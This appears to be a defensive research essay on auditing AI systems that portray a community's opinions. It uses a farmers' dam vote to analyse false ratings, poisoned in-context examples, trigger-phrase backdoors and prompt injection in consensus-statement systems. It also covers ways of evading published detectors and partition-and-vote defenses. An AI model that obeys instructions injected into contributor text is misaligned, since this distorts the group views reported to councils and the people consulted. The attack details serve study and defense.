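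A model portraying a group needs examples that match the group's spread of opinion, even if that spread is lopsided. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation Must Move Beyond Factual Grounding to Represent Diverse Opinions*, Agrawal, Nakkiran and colleagues (2026) propose this for questions such as what small business owners think of a tax policy. Their system uses a language model to label each stored text with its subject, the opinion it expresses and what is known about its author. They used Wasserstein distance to measure the gap between the spread of sentiment in the retrieved texts and the spread in the whole collection. The labels reduced this gap by 18% to 48% on a forum for online sellers and on hotel reviews.

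An auditor could use the same comparison on the farmers' bank, but should also check who the examples came from. On the sellers' forum, the retrieved texts covered a wider range of sentiment after labelling, but their coverage of business revenue bands fell from 78% to 68%. Agrawal and colleagues also treat the collection as a sample of the population. If the tenants never answered, a selection that matches the bank perfectly will still leave them out.

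### Making a dispute look settled

SPICA, the retrieval system described earlier, gives an operator or a group of contributors another way to influence the selection. It scores stored scenarios partly by how much a group's members agree, and the weights that Chen and colleagues fitted mostly favoured scenarios with more agreement. They didn't test what happens when someone manipulates the ratings, so the example below is invented.

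Ten farmers rate a response from 1 to 5. Five give it a 1 and five give it a 5. The average is 3, every rating is two points from it, and the variance is 4, which is as high as it can go. SPICA's agreement score for this response is the negative of that, −4. Now suppose someone adds twenty false ratings of 5. There are 25 fives and 5 ones, the average is 4.33, and

$$\text{variance} = \frac{25\,(5-4.33)^2 + 5\,(1-4.33)^2}{30} \approx 2.2$$

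The agreement score rises from −4 to about −2.2, so the matter looks more settled even though the ten real farmers disagree just as much as before. The average rating also rises by more than a point. The table shows the intermediate scores.

| False ratings of 5 added | Average rating | Agreement score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | −4.0 |
| 5 | 3.7 | −3.6 |
| 10 | 4.0 | −3.0 |
| 20 | 4.3 | −2.2 |

An operator can get the same result without any false ratings by deleting four of the five ratings of 1, which leaves five ratings of 5 and one of 1. The average is again 4.33 and the variance 2.2, because both depend only on the proportion of each rating. Deleting four ratings therefore has the same effect as adding twenty false ratings, and every remaining rating would pass a check of who supplied it.

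This is much easier with few raters. With two raters per group, as in SPICA's bank, ratings of 5 and 1 give an agreement score of −4. Replacing the rater who gave the 1 with someone who gives a 5 raises the score to 0.

Manipulating one response out of five moves the scenario's score by only a fifth as much as it moves that response's own score. How much this changes which examples are retrieved depends on the group's weights. Twenty false ratings would hardly affect the ranking if the weight on the score is near zero, but with a large weight they could bring a disputed scenario into the model's input as an example of what the group agrees on.

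An auditor can catch most of this by recording how many raters gave each rating, not just the variance. A count of "25 fives, 5 ones" shows that a minority exists. Comparing the number of raters for each scenario would reveal the twenty additions and the four deletions. The auditor could also recalculate the score using only randomly sampled members.

### Selection rules an auditor can check

Before running the dam question, the operator should decide which old questions qualify as examples, how many the model will see and in what order, which model and settings to use, and the exact wording of the prompt. Someone other than the consultant should approve these choices, because even a clear criterion such as "only questions about water supply" would exclude the vote on compulsory purchase.

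The rule should also cover near-duplicates, because a model can copy their results. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) shows how to report this. It compares predictions with and without real answers to other questions in the prompt, and gives separate results for the 61 of its 246 questions where the prompt included another question from the same set.

Cummins recommends choosing the settings on one part of the real data and testing them on another. The association could use 20 old questions to choose the settings and another 20 to test them. The test matters because settings can look excellent by luck. In Cummins's first study, the settings that did best on one half of the people came within 0.003 of the true correlation there, but missed it by 0.38 on the other half. In the second study, of 500 people, the match for the best settings fell only from 0.88 to 0.80.

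Drawing at random from the questions that qualify takes the choice away from the consultant. If five of the 16 questions come from a fair draw, all five will favour the dam about once in 728 draws, and at least four will do so about 3.6% of the time. An auditor who finds five favourable examples has good reason to ask how the operator chose them. The people who judge which results favour the dam shouldn't know which ones the operator used. Random selection is already normal in some research. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) gives each simulated respondent a prompt with up to three of that respondent's earlier answers, drawn at random, and a randomly chosen version of the instructions.

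A dishonest operator can make several fair draws and keep the one they like. Suppose the association once asked its members about a smaller reservoir, 30% supported it, and the model sees five individual answers. A single fair draw has a 16% chance of containing a majority of supporters, but the chance of getting at least one such draw in ten is 83%. To prevent this, the operator can publish the list of eligible answers and the drawing program first, and then start the program from a number that nobody controls, such as next Saturday's lottery result. Anyone can then rerun the draw and check that it gives the same examples. Using more examples also helps, because with 50 answers instead of five, a majority of supporters appears in only about one in 1,000 fair draws.

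If the examples are individual answers, the operator should draw them separately from each subgroup. A simple random draw of five members has a 40% chance of including none of the 200 large landowners and an 88% chance of including none of the 30 tenants. With 60 examples, the operator can take 10 from the large landowners and 50 from everyone else, which matches their shares of the membership, but the tenants would still get only one or two places. It would be better to draw a separate set of tenants' answers, ask the model to portray the tenants alone, and give that portrayal a weight of 2.5% in the total, so that the tenants' own figure remains visible.

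The operator should also publish a list of what they left out. For survey results, they can simply list all 40 questions with their results and give a reason for each one the model didn't see, such as "ten years old" or "about school buses". An auditor can then replace one of the examples with an omitted question and see whether the portrayal changes. Individual answers need more care, because a list of omitted tenants could identify them. The public list could give only the number of omissions by subgroup and reason, while the auditor gets the full version. Agrawal and colleagues note that the usual measures of retrieval quality can't detect what a system excluded, so without such a list an auditor may be unable to identify the omissions.

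Finally, the operator should repeat the draw, perhaps 200 times, and publish the range of results along with the main one. Cummins recommends a similar check for all the decisions in a simulation, using a specification curve, a graph of the results from every reasonable setup, sorted from lowest to highest. Specification curves come from ordinary statistics, where the same difficulty arises with real respondents. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), AI agents analysed one survey dataset on immigration and welfare in 4,392 ways, none with a major methodological error, and the estimated effects ranged from negative to positive.

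For the dam, a council could use the range to judge how much to rely on the headline figure. If support is between 27% and 34% in 95% of the draws, the choice of examples hardly matters. If it is between 15% and 60%, the council can't use the system to determine which side has the majority, and "30% support the dam" would be misleading even if it happened to be right. A published figure outside the range would need an explanation.

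All the draws come from the same bank, however, so they can agree closely and still be wrong. If 5% of the stored answers are false, a draw of 50 will contain two or three false answers on average, and a new draw will mostly replace them with other false ones.

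## Estimating how many false examples change the answer

Two or three false answers among 50 might reverse the dam portrayal or make no visible difference, depending on the model's prior and how much evidence each example adds. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) fits a formula that contains both quantities. An auditor can use it to estimate roughly how many false examples it would take to change a system's answer.

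### Examples as evidence

The formula describes a choice between two readings of the examples. For the farmers, suppose the false reading is that most members support the dam and the honest reading is that most oppose it. Let $p$ be the probability that the model answers according to the false reading. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, so 0 means even odds and a negative number favours the honest reading. With $N$ examples that all point to the false reading,

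$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

Here $b$ is the prior, $\gamma$ is the weight of the evidence, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly further examples lose their force. (The full formula has another term for activation steering, in which a researcher changes the model's internal state directly. Someone who controls only the prompt can't do that, so the term is zero here.)

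The model tips when the log-odds reach zero, which happens at

$$N^* = \left(\frac{-b}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

The table shows the probability of the false reading for two priors, using the invented values $\gamma = 0.6$ and $\alpha = 0.4$.

| False examples, with no honest ones | Strong prior against the false reading (b = −3) | Weak prior against it (b = −1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 27% |
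| 2 | 11% | 48% |
| 5 | 19% | 64% |
| 10 | 35% | 80% |
| 15 | 51% | 89% |
| 30 | 83% | 97% |

It takes about 15 false examples to change the answer with the strong prior and about 2.3 with the weak one. Each example multiplies the odds of the false reading by less than the one before, from 1.8 for the first to 1.13 for the fifteenth.

If the consultant's prompt has room for five examples, an attacker who supplies all five would usually fail to change the model's answer if the prior is strong and usually succeed if it is weak. By the same arithmetic, a model with a strong prior that farmers want the dam would need about 15 honest examples to change its answer.

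The estimate is also sensitive to its inputs. Tripling the prior from −1 to −3 multiplies the tipping point by six. With the strong prior, lowering $\gamma$ from 0.6 to 0.5 moves the tipping point to 20 examples, and raising it to 0.7 moves it to 11.

### How well the formula fits

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Each example consisted of a statement, a question asking whether the model would say something like it, and the yes or no answer that fitted a persona, such as someone who believes that life has no meaning. The fitting answer was "yes" for half of the statements and "no" for the other half, so a model couldn't succeed by always answering "yes". They used five personas and up to 128 examples, and measured how likely the model was to answer the next question as the persona would.

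The formula's predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's behaviour on held-out data across the five personas. It also predicted the tipping points well, with correlations of 0.97 for Llama, 0.97 for Gemma 2 9B and 0.91 for Qwen 2.5 7B. The tipping points varied a lot. Llama 3.1 70B, a larger model, began to match the persona after only a few examples. The 8B model needed many more examples to learn a scrambled set of labels for financial news than to learn the personas. An auditor therefore can't apply $b$ and $\gamma$ from a published study to farmers.

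The 0.98 doesn't show an auditor whether results with 10 examples predict results with 100, because the test held out steering strengths rather than numbers of examples. The formula also describes averages over many random prompts, so the answer to a single prompt may change after far fewer or far more examples than the formula predicts.

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) tested predictions for larger numbers of examples in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, using a related formula and tiny models trained on artificial text. They fitted four rival curves to the first 5% of the data points and predicted the rest. Their own formula had the lowest error, at 0.049, compared with 0.062 to 0.114 for the others. When they fitted the curves to all the data, the errors were all between 0.027 and 0.028. Because several curves can fit the same results, a close fit is weak evidence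 that a model is doing Bayesian inference.

### Adding honest examples

In practice, false examples will usually sit beside honest ones. Bigelow and colleagues' derivation suggests how to handle this, because it scores each reading by the number of examples that contradict it. If every example fits exactly one of the two readings, the formula becomes

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b + \gamma\,(\text{false} - \text{honest})\,N^{-\alpha}$$

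where $N$ now counts all the examples. This is an extrapolation, since every example in their experiments pointed the same way.

With the strong prior, 15 false examples alone gave the false reading a probability of 51%. Adding five honest examples cut this to 23%, and adding ten cut it to 10%. The attacker would need 33 false examples to get back above 50% against ten honest ones. If this is right, collecting more honest answers is a good defence.

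However, the calculation has to include honest members who agree with the attacker. In a fair draw of 50 individual answers, about 15 farmers would support the dam, 27 would oppose it and 8 would be undecided. If false "support" entries replace three of the opponents, the opponents' lead falls from 12 to 6. For a model with no prior either way, the probability of the false reading rises from 18% to 32%. Seven replacements would put the supporters ahead. An attacker therefore needs fewer false examples when the community is more evenly divided.

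### One false example can outweigh several honest ones

The extended formula assumes that an honest example cancels a false one. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (Jiao, Wang and Hu, 2026) tested something close to this on four small models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. In one task, the models had to work out which arithmetic operation the examples used. In the other, they had to learn what invented words meant, such as "blimontar glemorax" for "red hat". The models had to rely on the examples because they could only guess without them.

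The researchers then changed one example so that it followed a different rule. Accuracy fell by 16 percentage points on average and by as much as 58. It still fell when there were seven correct examples alongside the false one. Among the arithmetic answers that went from right to wrong, 81% followed the false example's rule in one model and 71% in another.

The extended formula can't produce drops this large. For a model with no prior either way, making one of eight examples false raises the probability of the false reading by at most 6 points, whatever the value of $\gamma$. With three examples, the limit is 23 points. The formula may therefore overestimate how well honest examples protect a portrayal.

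However, a single counterexample disproves an arithmetic rule, whereas farmers disagree with each other, so a model may treat one supporter among seven opponents as an ordinary minority. Larger models may also handle conflicting examples better. These are reasons to test the farmers' system directly, but not to assume that it is safe.

Jiao and colleagues also found that both rules were present in the models' middle layers, and that the models settled on one only in the last few layers. Some attention heads, the components that control how much each part of the input affects the rest, relied heavily on examples in particular positions. Switching off a few heads improved performance by over 10%. The consultant couldn't switch off heads in a commercial model, but could reorder the examples.

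### Order, mixture and framing

In *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, Dai and Patel (2026) mixed two kinds of examples in prompts for four safety-trained models. Adding more of one kind weakened the effect of the other in two of the models, had no significant effect in the third and slightly strengthened it in the fourth. So an auditor can't assume that adding honest examples will dilute false ones equally in every model.

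In three of the four models, examples close to the final question had more influence than earlier ones. *SMMILE* (2025), a set of medical questions with images, also found that models favour later examples. *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which reordering the same examples raised or lowered accuracy by about 15%, although it also cites a study in which ChatGPT favoured labels that came early in a list. The extended formula ignores these effects of order because it only counts examples.

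Contributors usually can't choose where their answers appear among the examples, but they can sometimes influence it. If the retrieval system puts the closest match last, someone can get the most influential position by wording an answer to resemble the dam question. The operator can prevent this by running the question several times with the examples in a different order each time, then averaging the results. This reduces the advantage of any one position, but the false example is still included in every run.

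The wording around the examples also matters. According to *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026), examples on one subject can change a model's answers on unrelated subjects, mainly when the prompt presents them as behaviour for the model to continue. The consultant should therefore present the farmers' answers as survey data about a named group, not as the model's own earlier replies.

### From two readings to percentages

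The consultant wants percentages, not a choice between two readings, and small numbers of false examples matter more for percentages. Coin flips show what an ideal calculation would look like. If a model has no information about a coin except $h$ heads in $t$ flips, and started with every possible bias equally likely, the best estimate of the chance of heads is

$$\frac{1+h}{2+t}$$

If heads means "supports the dam" and tails means "doesn't support it", three supporters in ten answers give an estimate of 4/12, or 33%. If someone changes two of the other answers to "support", the estimate rises to 50%. With $t$ answers, each changed answer moves the estimate by $1/(t+2)$, which is 14 points for five answers and about 2 points for 50. Changing three of 50 answers would move it by about 6 points. That probably wouldn't reverse the majority, but a shift of that size could still push the opposition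 below half.

Real models only partly follow this ideal. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) found that models shown flips of a biased coin broadly updated as Bayes' rule requires, and that most of the remaining error came from poor priors. The flips also outweighed an explicit statement about the coin's bias. If this holds for opinions, a line in the instructions such as "most members oppose the dam" may not stop a run of false examples from distorting the model's portrayal of the community.

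*BayesBench* (2026) gave models 100 flips of coins that landed heads 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. Predictions generally moved in the right direction, but smaller models often stayed too close to the middle, while larger models often moved too far towards 0 or 1. A model that overshoots could predict a large majority of farmers for the dam after seeing only a few false answers. It could also exaggerate agreement in an honest sample. Some of the error may come from the method, because the researchers used the probability the model gave to "heads" as its next answer, and Meister and colleagues got their worst results that way.

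### The poisoning experiments of 2024

*Data Poisoning for In-context Learning* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024) was, by its own account, the first study of poisoned in-context examples. Its attack, ICLPoison, kept each example's label but made at most five small changes to the wording, chosen to disturb the model's internal state. The researchers tested it on five classification tasks. The table gives the accuracy of two of the eight models when the attacker had replaced words with near-synonyms in every stored example. For comparison, it also gives their accuracy when the researchers kept the wording and gave the examples random labels.

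| Task | Llama 2 7B: original | Random labels | Altered wording | GPT-4: original | Random labels | Altered wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 89% | 82% | 19% | 95% | 93% | 82% |
| Grammar | 64% | 56% | 15% | 86% | 82% | 73% |
| Emotions in tweets | 73% | 44% | 12% | 85% | 82% | 81% |
| Poems | 63% | 51% | 18% | 72% | 64% | 57% |
| News topics | 73% | 57% | 14% | 90% | 87% | 83% |

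GPT-4 lost much less accuracy than Llama, partly because the researchers had no access to GPT-4's internal state and used Llama to design the changes. Llama's score of 19% on film reviews is strange, because there are only two labels and guessing would score about 50%. The model must have mostly given the wrong label or written something that was neither label.

Altering only some of the stored examples had a smaller effect. For Llama on film reviews, altering 10% of the examples lowered accuracy by more than 7 points, and altering 20% lowered it by 15. Having GPT-4 paraphrase the examples raised accuracy on film reviews from 20% to 80% when the attacker had added stray text, but only from 19% to 52% when the attacker had used synonyms.

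The random-label results are the least likely to carry over to group opinions. Wrong labels hardly mattered there because GPT-4 can already tell a positive film review from a negative one. But it can't have learned beforehand what these 1,200 farmers think about water charges. Their answers are the main new information in the prompt, so false ones would probably do more harm than the false labels did. Odd wording may do less harm, because many preference examples are ticked boxes or percentages, which a contributor can't reword.

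ICLPoison also only makes the model less accurate, whereas the dam's sponsor needs errors in one particular direction. *Universal Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Jia and colleagues, 2024) studied an attack that pushes the model towards one label. It puts a hidden trigger, such as a fixed phrase, into several correctly labelled examples that share that label. When the trigger also appears in the new question, the model tends to give the same label. In tests on film reviews, offensive language and news topics, the attack succeeded about 95% of the time on OPT, a family of open models. It succeeded in more than 80% of cases on Falcon 180B, the largest model tested.

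Accuracy on questions without the trigger barely changed, so an ordinary accuracy test would miss the attack. Checking the labels would miss it too, because they are all correct. The strongest of the five defences cut the attack's average success rate from 94% to 68% for triggers in the examples, but also lowered ordinary accuracy by almost 13 points.

This attack requires much more access than a typical contributor has, because the attacker must control the examples and either the new question or the template around it. In the farmers' case, the consultant could do this, as could an editor of the bank who knows exactly how the dam question will be worded. An auditor can ask several independently written versions of the question and see whether the answer changes. The auditor can also search for phrases from the question that appear in examples on only one side.

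*From Theory to Practice* (Jhuma and Faisal, 2025) comes closest to studying public opinion. It reports that altering examples of tweets about a respiratory virus changed 67% of the predicted sentiments. But the predictions came from a placeholder function that simulated the model. Its accuracy was 33% before the attack and 37% after it, close to the 33% expected from random guessing among three labels. The 67% figure is therefore almost no evidence of how a real model would respond to false opinions.

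### Measuring the tipping point

The auditor can measure the effect on the consultant's own system, using old survey questions with known results and a private copy of the example bank. The test could run like this:

1. Choose old questions on which the system gets the majority right with honest examples, and include some that divided the members.
2. For each question, replace one honest example with a false one, then two, then three, and so on, keeping the total the same.
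3. Repeat every step with many random selections and orders, and record both the percentages and how often the majority changes.
4. Fit the formula to the results with few false examples, and check its predictions against the results with many.

The fourth step matters because different curves can give similar values over a short range but different values beyond it. If the formula fails that check, the auditor should report only the measured results.

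Publishing only the average tipping point would also be a mistake. If the majority changes in half of runs with six false examples, but in 10% of runs with only two, an attacker with two false examples and several attempts may well succeed. The auditor should report the number of false examples at which the answer changes in, say, 5% of runs, and the number that moves any percentage by more than 5 points. The second number will usually be lower.

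### Training models to resist the examples

The influence of examples also grows predictably with their number in safety-trained models. Arora and colleagues compared two versions of Llama 3.1 8B and found that instruction tuning had lowered the model's prior for unwanted behaviour, but not its ability to learn that behaviour from examples. In the formula, such training makes $b$ more negative and leaves the effect of each example much the same, so the model still has a tipping point but needs more examples to reach it.

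More targeted training can do better. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, trained the same 8B model on about 4,000 examples. Some contained a long run of unacceptable answers followed by a proper one, and others were normal conversations or harmless patterns for the model to continue. After training, the influence of unacceptable answers grew much less as more were added, and sometimes didn't grow at all, in runs of up to 48 examples. The training worked best when combined with a filter that removes imitation conversation markers from submitted text. The model could still learn from ordinary examples, and it refused fewer harmless requests than before.

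This defence probably wouldn't help the farmers much. The model can learn to resist unacceptable answers because it can recognize them. But "I support the dam" is an acceptable answer whether a farmer or the dam's sponsor wrote it, and nothing in the text shows which of them did. Training a model to resist all examples about a group would protect it from false ones, but would also make it ignore the group's real views.

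### Separate blocks and a majority vote

Another defence limits how much any one example can affect the answer. The operator divides the stored answers into separate blocks, runs the dam question once with each block, and takes the majority answer. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020) introduced this approach for training data, training a separate model on each block. Using it on examples in a prompt is simpler because it requires no training.

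The guarantee holds because each false answer is in only one block, so it can change at most one vote. Suppose there are 15 blocks, and 12 report that most farmers oppose the dam while 3 report that most support it. If an attacker changes four votes, the result is still 8 to 7, but changing five would reverse it. Four false answers therefore can't reverse the result, however persuasive they are and however the model processes them. Even a hidden instruction in an answer can affect only that answer's block.

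The operator should assign each contributor to a block using only that contributor's code, for example by hashing it. If the operator assigns answers in order instead, deleting one entry shifts every later answer and may change several blocks. Retrieval has to take place within each block, or one false entry could affect which examples the other blocks receive. Repeated runs also have to give the same output, because random variation could change votes without any attack.

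The main drawback of splitting the bank into blocks is lower accuracy. Suppose the bank holds 75 honest answers that all agree, but the model has a strong prior toward the wrong answer. With the values used earlier, putting all 75 in one prompt would give the right answer with a probability above 99%. A block of five would usually fail, because the tipping point is about 15 examples. The likely result is a vote of 15 to 0 for the wrong answer, and an attacker would have to change eight blocks to correct it. The guarantee is only that the attack didn't change the result, so it can hold even when the result is wrong. *Learning and Certification under Instance-targeted Poisoning* (2021) proves that a majority of sub-models can stay accurate under attack, but the proof depends on each block having enough examples to learn from.

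Small blocks also vary by chance. In the earlier case of a smaller reservoir with 30% support, a fair draw of five answers contained a majority of supporters 16% of the time. Among 15 such blocks, two or three would have the wrong majority without any attack, so a bank with no false examples would produce a split of about 12 to 3. Closely divided communities get the least protection. If support were 45%, about six of the 15 blocks would have a majority of supporters, and the attacker would only have to change two blocks' votes.

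Dividing the answers into blocks makes sense because models don't simply count them, and a single false example can have far more than its share of influence, as it did in Jiao and colleagues' experiments. If models did only count answers, blocks would help the attacker. With 30% support among 75 answers, someone would have to change about 15 answers to reverse the overall count. With blocks, five or six might be enough if each landed in a block where the vote was close. An auditor could compare the two approaches on old questions before choosing one.

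*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) reduces this drawback by letting blocks overlap. For example, the operator could divide the bank into 30 pieces and copy each into two of 30 blocks. Each block would then hold, on average, as many examples as one of 15 separate blocks. A false answer would reach two of the 30 blocks, but it may not change both of their votes, so the attacker often needs more false answers than before.

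The consultant wants percentages, but a majority vote gives only the most common answer, so the 12 to 3 split doesn't mean that 80% of farmers oppose the dam. The consultant could instead ask each block for percentages and take the median (the middle value). If the 15 blocks give support figures of 16%, 18%, 20% and so on up to 44%, the median is 30%. An attacker who makes the four lowest blocks report 100% would raise the average to 52%, but the median only to 38%. Taking the median is a standard method in robust statistics, but it hasn't been tested on portrayals of groups. The medians for "support", "oppose" and "undecided" also may not add up to 100%.

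### Newer guarantees

Since 2024, several groups have adapted these methods to systems that retrieve text. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) describes a method in which a language model answers from each retrieved passage separately, and the keywords that enough of the answers share are then combined. The final answer can have a provable minimum quality under any attack that corrupts up to a given number of passages. Of the methods here, this is the closest to running separate blocks of farmers' answers through a language model. But it discards keywords that few answers share, which could remove the tenants' concerns in the farmers' case.

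The method in *ReliabilityRAG* (2025) would do more damage to a portrayal. It looks for the largest set of documents that don't contradict each other, which under certain conditions is very unlikely to contain a malicious one. This makes sense for facts, because accurate sources should agree, but honest farmers contradict each other about the dam. The largest consistent set would probably consist of opponents, and the system would discard the supporters as if they were attackers.

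*RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) explains that the guarantee for a majority vote applies only when the vote produces one decision. A retrieval system usually selects several documents, and a planted one can be included without being the top choice. An operator who uses voting only to choose the examples therefore can't claim the same protection for the final portrayal.

*Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) reports certified accuracy for classifiers that learn from a few examples. Certified accuracy is the share of test questions that the classifier answers correctly and would still answer correctly after any attack with up to a set number of poisoned examples. This would be a good measure for the farmers' old survey questions because wrong answers don't count towards it, even if no attack could change them.

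*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) extends partition-and-vote guarantees to generated text. In one test, an attacker manipulated 10% of the preference data used to train a one-billion-parameter model. For one target, the attack succeeded 35.7% of the time against a single model and 1.49% of the time against 20 models that were trained on separate parts of the data and voted on each piece of text. The attack was on training data, so the figures don't carry over to examples in a prompt, but the gap suggests that voting can work much better in practice than its worst-case guarantee.

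*PRA-RAG* (2026) offers a guarantee better suited to portrayals of a community's views. It proves an upper limit on how far poisoned passages can shift the combined meaning of the retrieved text, so the result doesn't have to be simply right or wrong. However, the limit applies to embeddings, and nobody has shown how to convert it into percentage points of support for a dam. The paper also focuses on false passages and doesn't address prompt injection.

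Until such a translation exists, the consultant can at least publish the votes of the separate blocks. Results of 12 to 3 and 8 to 7 lead to the same headline about the farmers, but it would take five changed votes to reverse the first and only one to reverse the second.

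## Combining many contributions into one statement

A council can learn from a vote of 12 blocks to 3 that most farmers probably oppose the dam, but not why, or what they might accept instead. Operators therefore often ask a model for a consensus statement, a short text that presents what several people's opinions have in common. The system has to work out what people think and then put it into words, and a contributor can interfere with either step.

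### How the Habermas Machine writes a statement

The best-known system of this kind is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind tested in the UK on groups of up to five people. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, describe the procedure:

1. Each member writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
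2. A language model drafts many candidate statements, for example 32.
3. Another model predicts, from each member's opinion, how that member would rank the candidates.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks one or more winners to show the group.
5. The members vote and write criticisms, and the system uses these to draft and rank revised statements.

Participants endorsed these statements more than those written by human mediators. When the researchers tested the system with parts removed, they found that the simulated election in steps 3 and 4 mattered most. The first statements weighted majority and minority views roughly in proportion to their numbers, and the revised ones tended to give the minority more than its share. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) points out that the minority has this influence only on average, so it doesn't protect the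 minority in any particular group.

In step 3, the model in effect portrays each member. If it misreads what a tenant wrote, it casts that tenant's vote wrongly, even if the voting rule is fair. Tessler and colleagues warn that this may happen more often to people who express themselves poorly in writing or don't naturally use standard English.

### One injected text in a small group

The UK experiment produced a public collection of opinions, which Gudiño, Zambrano and colleagues used to test prompt injection in the third chapter of *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*. The attacks were on opinions that a model had to summarize, not on preference examples, so the findings apply to the consultant's system only by analogy. But both systems put contributors' text into a model's input and report a group's view.

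The researchers used 62 policy questions that people could answer with yes, no or not sure. For each question, a model received three to six real opinions and wrote a consensus statement. The researchers then replaced one opinion with an injected text and had the model write a new statement.

Each set of opinions had up to 80 versions of the attack. About half favoured the policy and half opposed it. Some contained an instruction to abandon the model's task, while others contained a false claim that the task was finished, followed by a new task. The wording came in five styles: direct orders, claims that no agreement was possible, emotional appeals, invented experts and invented statistics.

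The test covered seven small models, including Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4.1 Nano and GPT-OSS 20B. A separate classifier labelled every opinion and every statement as agreeing with the policy, disagreeing with it or ambiguous. The researchers trained this classifier on labels from GPT-4o, which it matched about 98% of the time.

The researchers then defined the correct stance for each statement. A stance is correct if more than half of the opinions share it. For agreement or disagreement, exactly half of the opinions is enough, unless the other half takes the opposite side. In all other cases the correct stance is ambiguous. The researchers kept only the cases in which the model had followed this rule before the attack, which left 35,521 pairs of statements. The misalignment rate is the share of pairs in which the stance changed.

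The attacks often worked. When the injected text favoured the policy, 79.2% of ambiguous statements and 58% of disagreeing ones moved to agreement. When it opposed the policy, 49.2% of ambiguous statements and 35.3% of agreeing ones moved to disagreement. Ambiguous statements were the easiest to move in all seven models, presumably because an evenly divided group has no clear majority for the model to follow.

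This matters even for a community with a clear majority, if the operator divides it into small groups. If 55% of the farmers opposed the dam, 30% supported it and 15% were undecided, about 22% of random groups of five would have no majority answer.

Direct orders and claims that agreement was impossible changed the most statements, while invented experts, invented statistics and emotional appeals changed fewer. So the main weakness is that models can mistake a member's opinion for an instruction from the operator, rather than that they accept false claims. Fact-checking wouldn't catch an order, because an order isn't true or false.

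These rates probably overstate the danger to a larger system. In a group of five, the injected text was a fifth of the evidence. It also replaced an honest opinion, and if a group was split three to two, losing one of the three leaves a tie even without an attack. The models were also small, and leading models may resist injected orders better, although this test can't show whether they do.

### Unequal political effects

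Gudiño and colleagues compared the policy questions with the 2024 manifestos of 15 UK parties to find out who would benefit from such attacks. In nearly all the models, attacks that pushed towards the positions of right-wing unionist parties, such as the Conservatives and Reform UK, changed more statements than those that pushed towards the positions of left-wing parties they classed as pro-independence, such as the Scottish National Party and Plaid Cymru.

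I wouldn't read this as a general law about language models and the right, and the comparison has a weakness.

The parties don't all take positions on the same questions, so part of the difference may come from the questions rather than the politics. If the difference is real, though, equal numbers of attackers on both sides wouldn't cancel each other out. An auditor of the farmers' system should therefore test false entries for and against the dam separately, because an average could hide a weakness in one direction.

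### Three layers of defence

The researchers then built a defence for one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, and measured the misalignment rate as they added each layer.

| Defence | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| None | 57.9% |
| Detection | 47.7% |
| Detection and structured opinions | 41.6% |
| Detection, structured opinions and training to count stances | 20.2% |
| Calculator tool in place of the training | 29.6% |

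The detector was GPT-OSS-SafeGuard, an open model from OpenAI that checks a text against a written policy. It examined each opinion separately, and the system replaced each flagged opinion with a note saying it had been deleted. The detector caught 99.3% of the injected texts and flagged none of the genuine opinions.

Despite that success, the rate fell only from 57.9% to 47.7%. Most of the remaining errors can't have come from the injected texts, which were gone. The researchers now compared each statement with the majority among the remaining opinions, and Llama was bad at working out majorities. Even with no attack, 63% of its statements didn't match the majority rule.

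For the next layer, the system replaced each opinion with a stance from the classifier and a few bullet points from another language model. The model writing the statement never received the contributor's own words, so an instruction hidden in them was less likely to reach it.

The largest improvement came from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. Llama had to list each participant's stance and count the stances before writing the statement. It earned rewards for matching the majority, for staying close in meaning to the statement it would have written without an attack, and for using the right layout. Two other published defences, which train a model to resist injections or add text optimized for that purpose to its input, left the rate at 46% to 47%, about the same as the detector alone.

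Even with all three layers, 27% to 29% of disagreeing statements became ambiguous under attack. In the dam case, such a change would turn "most members oppose it" into "members are divided", which may be enough for the dam's sponsor.

The full defence also changed the stance of about 15% of statements when there was no attack. If every such change is an error, the defence does more good than harm only when attackers reach more than about 28% of groups:

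$$57.9a > 20.2a + 15(1-a) \quad\text{when}\quad a > 0.28$$

where $a$ is the share of groups under attack. This is a rough estimate, and it may be too harsh, because some of the changes could be corrections to statements that had missed the majority.

### Why adaptive attackers remain a problem

None of the injected texts came from someone who had studied the defence. A real attacker can download the same detector and privately test drafts until one passes. If each new draft had the same 0.7% chance of passing as the texts in the experiment, an attacker who tried 100 drafts would have about a 50% chance of finding one that passes. Gudiño and colleagues think any published detector has this limit. Their tests also left out injections that look more like computer code than human language.

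Converting opinions to bullet points has a similar limit. An attacker can try to word an injection so that it survives the conversion, or submit an ordinary false opinion, which contains no injection for a detector to find.

A stricter detector could silence honest people. The written policy in the experiment barred contributors from mentioning AI. Under that policy, a farmer who wrote "I oppose the dam, and I don't want an AI summing up my views" could lose their say on the dam. It would be safer to send flagged opinions to a person and publish how many the system left out.

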